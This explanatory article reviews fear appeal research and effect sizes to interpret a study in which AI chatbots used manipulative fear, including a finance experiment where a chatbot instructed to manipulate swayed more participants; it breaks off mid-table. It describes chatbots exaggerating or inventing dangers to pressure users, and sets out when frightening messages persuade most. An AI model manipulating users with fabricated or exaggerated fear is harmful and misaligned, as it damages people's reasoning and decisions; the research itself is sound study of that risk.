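# When fear used by AI chatbots changes people's decisions: what fear appeal research predicts

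## Fear appeals and how their effects are measured

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and states or implies how to avoid it. Health campaigns, advertisers and politicians have long used such messages, and psychologists have run experiments on them since the 1950s. On average, those experiments show a modest persuasive effect. Chatbots now produce fear appeals too. By contrast, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reported that people who talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro were less likely to follow it in conversations where it appealed to fear.

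In an invented example, a person with £20,000 in an ordinary savings account asks a chatbot whether to leave it there. One reply might be, "Inflation is eating your savings. In the last price surge, people who stayed in cash lost a fifth of what their money could buy, and you are sitting exactly where they sat." A second reply might say the same and add, "Moving half of it into an inflation-linked account takes ten minutes in your banking app, and that half will keep pace with prices." Which reply would change the person's decision depends partly on how the extra sentence affects them and partly on what counts as a change.

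### The parts of a fear appeal

Both replies present a threat, which in fear appeal research means the danger as the message presents it or as the reader perceives it. It doesn't mean that the speaker is threatening the reader. Severity is how bad the danger is, in this case the loss of a fifth of the money's value. Susceptibility is how likely the danger is to affect this particular reader, as conveyed by "you are sitting exactly where they sat".

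Experimenters can vary susceptibility and severity separately. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), illustrates this with messages about breast cancer from a 1984 experiment. To raise susceptibility, the experimenters followed the statistic that one woman in fourteen develops the disease with a statement that the reader was at risk too. To vary severity, they compared breast cancer with uterine cancer, from which 90 to 95% of patients recover, in the frightening version, and with lung cancer, which kills 90%, in the milder version.

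The second savings reply also recommends a specific action, moving half the money, and gives two assurances about it. Response efficacy is the belief, or the message's assurance, that the action removes the danger ("that half will keep pace with prices"). Self-efficacy is the belief, or the assurance, that one can carry it out ("ten minutes in your banking app"). The first reply only implies a recommendation. The saver gathers that the money should not stay where it is but has to work out the rest alone.

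People who evaluate AI systems use "efficacy" differently from fear appeal researchers. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of its study, uses "efficacy" for whether the AI succeeds in changing minds and "propensity" for how often it tries manipulative tactics. From here on, "efficacy" always means response efficacy or self-efficacy, and "propensity" keeps DeepMind's meaning. A chatbot's "success rate" is the share of people who change their belief or behaviour in the direction it argues for.

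Depicted fear is how frightening a message's content is, and felt fear is what the reader experiences. The two can differ, since a message with frightening content may leave its reader calm. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that only 71 of the 248 studies in their pool had measured felt fear, mostly to check that the message was as scary as intended. Psychologists have therefore mainly tested frightening content. Evaluators who search chatbot transcripts for fear appeals also look at content, so the two kinds of evidence match on this point at least.

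A reader who does feel afraid may act to remove the danger, as the saver who moves the money does. Psychologists call this danger control. The reader may instead act only to remove the unpleasant feeling, for example by closing the chat and thinking about something else, which they call fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists avoidance, playing down the danger and rejecting the message as forms of fear control. Such escapes are called defensive avoidance. Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that people show when they feel pressure on their freedom to choose. A message backfires if it moves people away from what it recommends, which is different from having no effect.

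### Warning, manipulation and coercion

King contrasts a model that gives a user facts for a well-informed healthcare decision with one that uses fear to pressure the user into a harmful decision. The example is clear, but it conveniently has the honest model help the user and the frightening model harm them. How a message influences someone is a separate question from whether that person ends up better off.

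*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome harm from process harm. Outcome harm comes from what the persuasion leads to, such as a worse decision. Process harm is damage to the person's own reasoning, whatever they end up deciding. Drawing on the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, the paper describes two ways manipulation can cause process harm. It can bypass reasoning by working outside the person's awareness, or counter it by triggering an emotion that the person notices but that runs against their considered judgement. Manipulative fear will often work in the second way, because the person knows they are frightened.

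An honest warning gives true and relevant information about a danger, in proportion to its seriousness. It may still frighten people, which is acceptable because, as El-Sayed and colleagues note, good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. Such a warning does no process harm, but it can do outcome harm. In their example, someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An accurate warning about inflation could likewise lead a saver to lock money away a month before needing it for a house deposit.

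A fear appeal is manipulative when it exaggerates the danger or makes it up. This causes process harm even when the outcome is good, as when an invented statistic scares someone into switching to a better savings account. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as an automated judge to look for eight manipulative cues, which are passages in the chatbot's replies that use a listed tactic, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. They define an appeal to fear as stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones.

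The DeepMind cue is much narrower than the psychologists' definition of a fear appeal because it excludes truthful, proportionate warnings. Under the psychologists' definition, a truthful leaflet about cancer screening is a fear appeal. Many of the classic experiments used real hazards, such as smoking and HIV, and recommended something in the reader's interest. A finding about one kind of message may therefore not apply to the other, even though both are called appeals to fear.

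Coercion leaves the person no real choice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. A message like "Transfer the money or I will send these messages to your employer" is closer to coercion than to a warning, because the speaker controls the danger and offers to withhold it if the person complies.

None of these distinctions is sharp. The same paper lists threats alongside fearmongering as manipulative strategies, and notes that real conversations mix honest and manipulative persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites the health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Wording alone doesn't always show whether a message is manipulative. The savings replies are blunt warnings if savers really did lose a fifth of their purchasing power and this saver's position is like theirs, but they are manipulation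 if the model invented the figure. A judge who reads only the transcript may be unable to tell which.

### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers who report that a fear appeal "worked" can mean different things, because the outcomes they measure range from a passing feeling to an action that requires some sacrifice.

| Outcome | For the saver | How researchers can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt fear | Worries about inflation | Ratings of how afraid the message made people |
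| Attitude | Thinks that staying in cash is unwise | Scales running from wise to foolish, or beneficial to harmful |
| Intention | Plans to switch accounts | Agreement with statements about future plans |
| Cheap action | Asks to speak to an adviser | Agreeing to a consultation, signing a petition |
| Costly action | Moves the money | Staking or giving up part of a cash bonus |

A person may come to believe something without intending to act on it, or intend to act and never do so. Many people, for example, believe they should save differently and intend to, but never make the change. Studies counted as measuring behaviour also vary in how reliably they measure it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that many relied on people's own yes-or-no reports, while others used observations such as medical records.

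The finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows how much results depend on which outcome is measured. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then either talked to a chatbot that promoted one of the funds or read information cards that favoured one. Among those who had initially favoured the other fund, 65% switched after talking to a chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics, against 35% of those who read the cards. The experimenters later offered everyone a small bonus (£1 in Britain, $1 in the United States) to keep or to stake on their chosen strategy. The gap was smaller on this measure, at 62% against 52%.

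These figures are for whole conversations, not for fear alone. The top rung measures commitment to a decision more directly than obedience to the chatbot, because participants staked the bonus on whatever allocation they had settled on, even if the chatbot had argued against it. About a pound was at stake.

### Effect sizes and what they mean for a decision

When the outcome is a score, researchers usually report d, the standardised mean difference. They subtract the comparison group's average from the average of the group that saw the frightening message, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose savers rate the idea of switching accounts from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25. A d of 0.29 then means the frightened group's average is about 7 points higher. Because d has no units, researchers can pool studies that used different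 scales. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average d of 0.29 across their 248 samples. In their coding, a negative d would mean the message backfired.

When the outcome is yes or no, a common measure is the odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In the finance experiment, 713 people in the manipulative condition staked some of the bonus and 431 did not, which gives odds of 1.65. Among the card readers, 531 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 1.09. The odds ratio is therefore 1.52, where 1 would mean no difference.

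The share of people who staked money was about 20% higher, at 62% against 52%. Reading the odds ratio as "52% more likely" overstates this difference, and *Core concepts in statistics and research methods* (2025) notes that clinicians often misread odds ratios in this way. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares only when the event is rare.

Odds ratios also sit on a lopsided scale. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, point out that a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) ought to cancel out, yet their average is 1.25. Statisticians therefore work with the natural logarithm, ln, which turns the pair into −0.69 and 0.69. The logarithm also gives a bridge between the two measures:

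ln(odds ratio) = 1.81 × d

Tannenbaum and colleagues used this formula to turn yes-or-no results into d. In the underlying model, each person has a hidden leaning towards the option and chooses it once the leaning passes some threshold. These leanings follow the logistic curve, a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81. If a message shifts everyone's leaning by d standard deviations, the log odds of choosing the option therefore rise by 1.81 × d.

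Run in the other direction, the formula turns an average from the fear appeal experiments into a change in a decision. Take an option that 10% of people would choose anyway:

1. With d = 0.29, ln(odds ratio) = 1.81 × 0.29 ≈ 0.525, so the odds ratio is about 1.69.
2. The starting odds are 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.111. Multiplied by 1.69, they become about 0.188.
3. The new rate is 0.188 / 1.188 ≈ 15.8%.

So about six more people in every hundred would choose the option. The size of the increase depends on the starting share. The same odds ratio raises a share of 1% to only 1.7%, and a share of 50% to 63%.

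This calculation assumes that the pooled d applies to a yes-or-no decision. The 0.29 blends attitudes, intentions and behaviours, and 170 of the 248 samples had data on only one of the three. Some evidence supports treating them alike. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the measures were highly consistent in the 17 samples that had all three. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, also cite earlier work in which comparisons between messages gave equivalent average effects on different persuasion outcomes. But 17 samples are not many, and few of the behaviours in such studies resemble moving one's savings, so the 15.8% is better used as a benchmark than as a forecast.

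A further complication is that some of the pooled studies compared a frightening message with no message, while others compared it with a neutral or milder one. O'Keefe and Hoeken left the Tannenbaum analysis out of their review for this reason, since they wanted to know which of two messages persuades more. The distinction matters for chatbots because a reply that frightens the saver may be much more persuasive than no reply but no more persuasive than a calm explanation of inflation.

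A 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range for such an average effect. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new message of the same kind should fall, and it is wider because effects differ from message to message. With enough studies, researchers can estimate the average very precisely even when the effects of individual messages vary widely.

The confidence and prediction intervals can differ greatly in width, as they do in research comparing strong and weak threat appeals. Across 48 comparisons with 6,432 participants, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the stronger version had an average advantage of r = 0.10, a correlation equivalent to a d of about 0.20. The confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.18, so the average advantage is probably real, but the prediction interval ran from −0.40 to 0.55. By the same arithmetic as before, if 10% of people chose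 the option after the weak version, the prediction interval implies that anywhere from about 2% to about 55% would choose it after the strong one.

A reply that a chatbot writes for one worried saver is a new message, so the wide prediction interval applies to it. Even that interval may be too narrow. According to *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026), a prediction interval covers new studies done under similar conditions, and it is not obvious that an exchange with a chatbot is similar to reading a leaflet.

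## Meta-analyses: how much frightening messages change people on average

Psychologists had pooled fear appeal experiments at least eight times before 2015, and their conclusions ranged from a positive effect to none to a negative one. Two of these meta-analyses introduced ideas that later researchers kept testing. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones but can also cause defensive avoidance and reactance. De Hoog and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, separated the severity of a threat from people's susceptibility to it. They expected severity to affect people's attitudes toward an action, and susceptibility to affect whether they intend to take it and actually do.

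Tannenbaum and colleagues tried to settle the disagreements by pooling many more experiments. The average effect they found, d = 0.29, is still the usual starting point for estimating how much a frightening message changes people.

### What went into the average

The team searched the literature up to February 2015, screened 430 reports and kept 127 articles, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study had to be an experiment in which one group saw a message designed to frighten and another saw a less frightening message or none. It also had to measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour in both groups and include enough statistics to calculate an effect.

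When a study had several possible comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening message with the least frightening condition available. They preferred a group that saw no message, then one that saw a neutral message, and then one that saw a mildly frightening message. Because this makes the contrast as large as each study allows, the average of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) probably overstates the effect of making an existing warning scarier. The 0.20 from O'Keefe and Hoeken is a better guide to that effect.

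Tannenbaum's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, gives average effects of 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so these experiments don't clearly show a weaker effect on behaviour than on intentions. However, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a newer systematic review of 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024, found that fear appeals influenced attitudes and information processing more than the intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the 54 articles measured behaviour, and it found no difference.

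In PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*, Dolores Albarracín, a co-author of the 2015 analysis, called the change "significant though small", which fairly describes the average effect of d = 0.29. She also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which the average does not support. A d of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a choice by about 1.7 and the probability by less. Doubling the probability would require a d of at least 0.38, even for a rare choice.

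### Feeling more afraid and choosing differently

In the 71 samples where experimenters measured how afraid people felt, the frightening messages raised fear by d = 1.00 (0.83 to 1.18). The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the same samples was only 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the frightening message was more afraid than 84% of the comparison group, and their attitudes, intentions and behaviour were closer to the recommendation than those of 62% of that group.

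Even the smaller change may not be due to fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that a frightening message can also arouse disgust or anger, and that most studies never checked which emotion people felt.

*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, which pooled experiments from 1990 to 2011, discusses why frightening people might not change what they do. It cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argued that knowing someone is afraid isn't enough to predict whether they will sell shares, check the forecast or run away. It also describes a theory by Baumeister and colleagues that emotions mainly give people feedback on what they have done. A driver who has a fright while overtaking on a bend forms a rule against doing it again, and that rule changes their later driving. A frightening film about someone else's crash may not teach that lesson. In the 2015 pool,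 the 27 samples on driving safety showed an average effect of 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

On this evidence, users' reports of how much a chatbot frightened them would be a poor measure of how much it changed their choices.

### Which actions, messages and audiences show larger effects

Tannenbaum and colleagues also divided their samples by the kind of message, the action it recommended and the audience. They counted two groups of samples as different only if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

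| Group of samples | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Message raised severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
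| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |
| Text | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
| Pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |
| Health topics | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 202 |
| Other topics | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 43 |

Frightening messages had about twice the effect on one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination or signing up for a training course, as on actions that people must keep repeating, such as exercise. If 10% of people would take a one-time action such as moving savings to another account anyway, a d of 0.43 would raise that share to about 19%, while a d of 0.21, the effect for repeated actions, would raise it to about 14%. But the studies were not randomly assigned to one kind of action or the other, and Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that some other difference between the two sets of studies may explain the gap. Messages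 with efficacy statements also had larger effects on average.

Severity seems to matter less than susceptibility in changing behaviour. For messages that raised only severity, the interval for the effect on behaviour was −0.08 to 0.42, which is compatible with no effect. For messages that raised only susceptibility, it was 0.01 to 0.88, which is weak evidence of an effect because it only just excludes zero. For messages that raised both, it was 0.24 to 0.63. In the savings example, "you are sitting exactly where they sat" may therefore do more to persuade a saver to move their money than the figure for how much other savers lost.

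Severity alone changed both attitudes and intentions, although De Hoog and colleagues had predicted it would change only attitudes.

The difference between students and the general population could matter a great deal for chatbots, because most of their users are not undergraduates. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not treat the two groups as different because their confidence intervals overlap between 0.24 and 0.29. That rule is strict, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the groups differ. The gap between the two averages is 0.20, with a confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.37 when standard errors are calculated from the published intervals. The team made many such comparisons, so one gap of this size could be due to chance. Still, the general-population average of 0.14 may be the better benchmark for a general audience. An effect of that size would raise the share of people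 making a choice from 10% to only about 12.5%.

Frightening messages in text worked at least as well as those in pictures and video, and messages on topics outside health worked about as well as those on health. Both findings are mildly relevant to chatbots. The team could not test whether it matters who sends the message, because most studies gave too little detail about the source.

### Whether more fear persuades more

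Suppose a chatbot could send the saver one of three warnings. A mild one mentions that inflation erodes cash, a stronger one says that savers lost a fifth of their purchasing power, and an extreme one describes an old age spent in poverty. Under the linear model, persuasion keeps rising as messages become more frightening, so the extreme warning should work best. Under the inverted-U model, which goes back to Hovland and colleagues in 1953, persuasion rises to a peak and then falls because very frightening content leads people to defensive avoidance, so the stronger warning should work better than the extreme one.

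Earlier meta-analyses favoured the linear model, but they included studies that compared only two levels of fear. Detecting a curve requires at least three levels, and researchers cannot easily match levels across studies, since one laboratory's "high" may be another's "moderate". Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level with the middle one in the 21 samples that had three or more levels. The average difference was d = −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They concluded that depicted fear probably has a maximum useful level, beyond which adding more neither helps nor harms.

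These figures are consistent with a plateau between the middle and most frightening versions, or with a modest gain or loss. The most frightening version did better in nine samples, the middle version did better in ten, and two showed no difference. Removing one sample of 59 people, which had a d of −2.58, moves the simple average of the results from −0.06 to +0.06.

The answer also depends on the statistical model. Tannenbaum's dissertation analyses the ten samples that measured behaviour with two models. A fixed-effect model assumes that all studies estimate one true effect, so the largest studies dominate. With that model, high fear beat moderate fear by 0.15 (0.04 to 0.25). A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ from study to study, and it gave −0.04 (−0.63 to 0.56). The ten results differed far more than chance would explain, so the random-effects model is more suitable,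 but its interval is too wide to show whether high or moderate fear changes behaviour more.

Defenders of the inverted U can argue that experiments have never frightened people enough to reach the point where more fear persuades less, because terrifying people would be unethical. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* tested this by comparing the fear that 80 experimental messages produced with the fear that people reported after events such as wars and hurricanes. The levels were about equal, at 2.15 for the messages and 2.01 for the events on the paper's standardised scale. The paper concludes that the straight-line relationship between fear and persuasion in earlier meta-analyses is probably accurate. This is some evidence against the objection, though people may use a rating scale differently for a leaflet than for a hurricane.

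Some of the dispute may come from confusing two questions. One is whether people who feel more afraid than others are also more persuaded, and the other is how persuasion relates to the rise and fall of fear in a single person. Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, reanalysed an existing data set and found that fear within individuals followed a curve that predicted persuasion and differed between groups of people.

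*Threat Appeals* (2017) examined both questions in one experiment, in which 259 people saw a message recommending screening by colonoscopy. Between people, persuasion increased with fear in a straight line. Within people, the relationship was an inverted U. Both models could therefore be right, one about differences between people and the other about changes within a person. Most experiments cannot show the within-person pattern because they only compare groups. So far, the evidence for it here comes from two data sets, both about health.

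### The spread around the average

A 1974 drug education experiment by Smart and Fejer, which contributed three samples to the 2015 pool, shows how widely results can vary. The frightening message had almost no effect on intentions about marijuana, with a d of −0.05 among people who did not use it and −0.17 among those who did. For a fictional drug, which no participant could have known anything about, d was 1.66. This is a single experiment with only 194 people in the fictional-drug sample, but the result is worrying because a chatbot can invent a danger that its user cannot check against experience.

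Tannenbaum and colleagues measured the overall variation in effects with a statistic called Q, which adds up each study's squared distance from the average, weighted by the study's precision. If all 248 samples shared one true effect and differed only by chance, Q should be about 247, but it was 1,287. The team also reported an I² of about 85%, which is the share of the observed variation beyond what chance would produce. As O'Keefe and Hoeken explain, this percentage does not show how far apart the effects are, so a prediction interval is needed for that.

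The 2015 paper does not give one, but its figures allow a rough estimate:

1. The variation beyond chance is 1,287 − 247 = 1,040.
2. In a study with two equal groups, the precision of d is about a quarter of the number of people. Across the pool that comes to 27,372 / 4 ≈ 6,843. A correction for the unequal sizes of the samples lowers it to about 6,740.
3. Dividing 1,040 by 6,740 gives a variance of about 0.154 for the true effects, and so a standard deviation of about 0.39.
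4. The average itself is slightly uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.03. Including it barely changes the standard deviation.
5. The 95% prediction interval is 0.29 ± 1.97 × 0.39, or roughly −0.5 to 1.1.

Calculating the interval from the paper's I² instead of Q makes it slightly wider, about −0.6 to 1.2. If 10% of people would make a choice anyway, the Q-based interval of −0.5 to 1.1 means that between about 4% and 45% would make it after a frightening message.

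The interval O'Keefe and Hoeken published for strong versus weak threat appeals runs from about −0.9 to 1.3 when converted from correlations to d, so the rough estimate above may be too narrow.

Wide prediction intervals are normal in persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies, with 280,591 participants, of 30 choices that a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The median advantage of the better option was r = 0.10. They note that this would be a difference of three points if persuasiveness had a scale like that of IQ scores. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that was better on average would sometimes be worse. The choice between strong and weak threat appeals had the widest interval.

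Specifying the conditions, for example by looking only at one kind of audience, mostly did not shrink the spread. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 averages for a single condition and 214 for a pair of conditions, and all but six of the 307 prediction intervals still included zero. They acknowledge that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet, since most meta-analysts code only what is easy to read off a published report. For now, the differences in the table of group averages justify raising or lowering the expected effect of a message, but they don't make the effect of any one message predictable.

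### Missing studies

The average could also be too high if researchers left weak results unpublished. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. When small studies with weak results go unpublished, the remaining small studies tend to show larger effects than the big, more precise ones. In their data, effect size and precision were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.02). Unpublished work and conference papers had an average effect of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for journal articles, although only 22 samples came from outside journals.

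These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that selective reporting may inflate the averages in their review too, and that it is hard to detect. They also calculate that an experiment needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of r = 0.10. The median study in the meta-analyses they reviewed had 161 participants. Studies this small will often miss a real effect, and a larger share of their positive results will be false than in larger studies.

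Some data were also unavailable because articles didn't report the necessary statistics. Tannenbaum and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 39 such articles and received usable data for three.

### Whether fear appeals never backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues wrote that there are "no identified circumstances under which [fear appeals] backfire". This is correct as a statement about averages, because none of the groups of samples they examined had an average effect clearly below zero. The lowest was −0.11 (confidence interval −0.41 to 0.18), for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem.

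About 70 of the 248 samples, or nearly three in ten, had a negative d. Chance explains only some of these. If every message had a true effect of 0.29, a sample of 75 people would still come out negative about one time in ten. If the true effects instead follow a bell curve with the standard deviation estimated above, roughly a quarter of fear appeals do worse than whatever the experimenters compared them with.

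An average can also combine opposite effects. In a 1999 experiment by Keller, women who regularly used condoms responded to a frightening message as intended (d = 0.66), but women who did not, and so had more reason to change, responded in the opposite direction (d = −0.68). The samples were small (34 and 27 women), so the exact figures are unreliable.

If the comparison group saw a milder warning, a negative d may mean only that both messages helped and the milder one helped more, not that the frightening one backfired. To show true backfire, a study must compare the frightening message with no message, or people's views with their own earlier ones. The pool mixes all these comparisons, so we can't calculate the rate of true backfire from it. The rate is unlikely to be zero, but it may be well below a quarter, particularly if some of the spread comes from poor measurement in small studies.

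The central puzzle therefore looks a little less strange. The positive average of 0.29 does not guarantee that a new kind of frightening message will work. If a chatbot's fear appeals persuaded fewer people than its other replies, that result would be within the range of earlier experiments.

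## Whether fear works only when the message offers a way out

Many psychologists think that efficacy explains why some frightening messages persuade and others don't. A saver who hears only the bad news about inflation may look for a solution, or may decide not to think about it. Some theorists expect a message without a solution to have less effect, while others expect it to backfire.

### Three theories of how people respond to a threat

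*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) traces these theories back to Hovland and colleagues, who treated fear as a drive. In their account, fear is unpleasant, so people look for relief, and they follow a message's advice if doing so relieves the fear.

Howard Leventhal's parallel process model (1970) distinguishes danger control, which is an effort to reduce the threat, from fear control, which is an effort to reduce the fear. A frightening message can start both at the same time, and they may conflict. The saver might compare accounts one evening to control the danger, then leave the next bank statement unopened to control the fear. Leventhal did not give a precise rule for which process would dominate.

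Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory (1975, revised in 1983) puts less weight on the emotion and more on two judgements that people make. Threat appraisal is a judgement about the danger, and coping appraisal is a judgement about the remedy:

threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of carrying on as before

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − response costs

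The signs show only whether a belief makes people more or less inclined to protect themselves. For the saver, the rewards of carrying on include instant access to the money and no paperwork. Response costs are what the remedy demands, such as an hour of filling in forms or a penalty for early withdrawal. Someone could therefore believe everything a message says about the danger and the remedy, and still do nothing because the remedy is too much trouble or too expensive.

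Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) combines Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's judgements and puts the judgements in order. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model to drivers who text:

1. The driver judges how bad a crash would be and how likely they are to have one. If the threat seems trivial, the message has no further effect.
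2. If the threat seems serious, the driver considers whether they could stop texting and whether stopping would keep them safe.
3. A driver who believes both stops texting, which is danger control.
4. A driver who doubts either one reduces the fear instead, for example by deciding that they can text safely. This is fear control.

Moussaoui and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on the balance between perceived threat and perceived efficacy. Making a message scarier without adding reassurance could therefore tip a person from danger control into fear control, which would be one explanation for an inverted U.

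The table shows what each theory predicts for the four combinations of threat and efficacy. High and low refer to what the reader believes, which may differ from what the message says.

| The reader perceives | Leventhal | Rogers | Witte |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threat, high efficacy | Both processes start, and danger control has a clear route | Strong motivation to take the advice | Danger control: the reader takes the advice |
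| High threat, low efficacy | Both processes start, but only fear control has a clear route | Little motivation to take the advice | Fear control: the reader denies, avoids or resists the message |
| Low threat, high efficacy | Little of either process | Little motivation, because there is little to protect against | No response, because the reader never gets as far as judging efficacy |
| Low threat, low efficacy | Little of either process | Little motivation | No response |

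All three theories predict that a message works best when it conveys both a threat and a remedy. They differ most clearly on messages that combine high threat with low efficacy. Witte's model predicts that people will defend themselves against such a message, which could leave them further from the recommended action than if they had never seen it.

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that fear needs efficacy. The strong hypothesis is that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire. The weak hypothesis is that they have less effect than appeals with such statements, and possibly none. If the chatbot in the DeepMind study frightened people without offering a way out, the weak hypothesis would explain why fear added little, but only the strong one would explain why it moved people away from the chatbot's advice.

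### Experiments that vary threat and efficacy separately

The cleanest test is a full factorial design, which needs four groups. In the savings example, one group would read a mild description of inflation and another a frightening one, both without a remedy. Two more groups would read the same descriptions with an assurance that an inflation-linked account works and is easy to open. Experimenters can then measure the effect of threat with and without the assurance. If the two effects differ, threat and efficacy interact.

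*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that had this design and measured behaviour. Six studies qualified, after a search of the publications in earlier meta-analyses and some others. Threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat and d = 0.71 for efficacy).

The strong and weak hypotheses differ in the effect they predict for threat when efficacy is low. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* (Brewer, Hall and Noar, 2018) lists two estimates of this effect from the same meta-analysis, −0.31 from six studies and −0.14 from seven. Neither differs significantly from zero.

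The six-study estimates are enough to sketch all four groups. Set the average of the group with low threat and low efficacy at 0, in standard deviations:

1. Raising threat alone changes the average by −0.31, to −0.31.
2. Raising efficacy when threat is already high adds 0.71, which brings the average to 0.40.
3. Threat adds 0.31 when efficacy is high, so the group with high efficacy and low threat must be at 0.40 − 0.31 = 0.09.

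The last figure is close to zero, as it should be if efficacy matters only under high threat. Suppose 10% of people in the group with low threat and low efficacy would take the recommended action. The conversion from d to a yes-or-no choice then gives these shares:

| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 10% | 12% |
| High threat | 6% | 19% |

This is only a sketch, because it treats separately pooled averages as if they came from one experiment, but it shows how much an overall average could hide. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports that Peters and colleagues found a non-significant overall effect of fear appeals on behaviour, 0.11 across eight studies.

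The 6% is the least certain number in the table. An estimate of 0.31 in either direction is significant only if its standard error is below about 0.16. The high-efficacy estimate was significant and the low-efficacy estimate wasn't, so the low-efficacy standard error must be at least that large. The 95% confidence interval for low efficacy therefore runs from −0.62 or below to zero or above, which means the six studies can't distinguish a serious backfire from no effect.

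### Messages with and without an efficacy statement

Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data because they did not require a factorial design. They recorded whether each frightening message contained any efficacy statement, which could be about the action, the reader's ability, or both. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples with a statement and 0.21 in those without.

Brewer and colleagues break these results down by outcome:

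| Outcome | Samples | d with an efficacy statement | d without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 110 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Intentions | 161 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Behaviour | 70 | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |

None of the averages is negative, so Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the strong hypothesis and accepted the weak one. But the data do not clearly show that a frightening message without an efficacy statement changes behaviour. The comparisons are also between different experiments, so the ones with efficacy statements may also have used better-written messages or recommended easier actions.

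Witte and Allen reached a similar conclusion in their earlier *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*. Strong fear produced the most behaviour change when combined with high efficacy, and the most defensive responses when combined with low efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín criticise that analysis for using an ordinary analysis of variance, when the standard methods for pooling studies would have been more suitable, and for counting a message as high in efficacy if it had either kind of assurance.

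### Whether the action works and whether the reader can do it

Bigsby and Albarracín examined the two kinds of assurance separately. They searched for studies up to September 2019, screened 821 manuscripts and kept 84, which provided 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Each comparison tested a frightening message against a milder one, a neutral one or no message, and measured intentions, behaviour or both. The overall effect was 0.31.

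Coders then read each message, or a description of it, and recorded whether it affirmed efficacy, denied it or left it out. One HIV message affirmed response efficacy by saying that condoms could prevent infection. Another version denied it by saying that infection was possible even with a condom. A message urging people to seek help affirmed self-efficacy by saying "It'll be easy, don't worry", while another version denied it by saying that seeking help would probably be pretty difficult.

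| What the message did | Response efficacy: d (comparisons) | Self-efficacy: d (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed it | 0.35 (81) | 0.29 (44) |
| Left it out | 0.18 (60) | 0.31 (104) |
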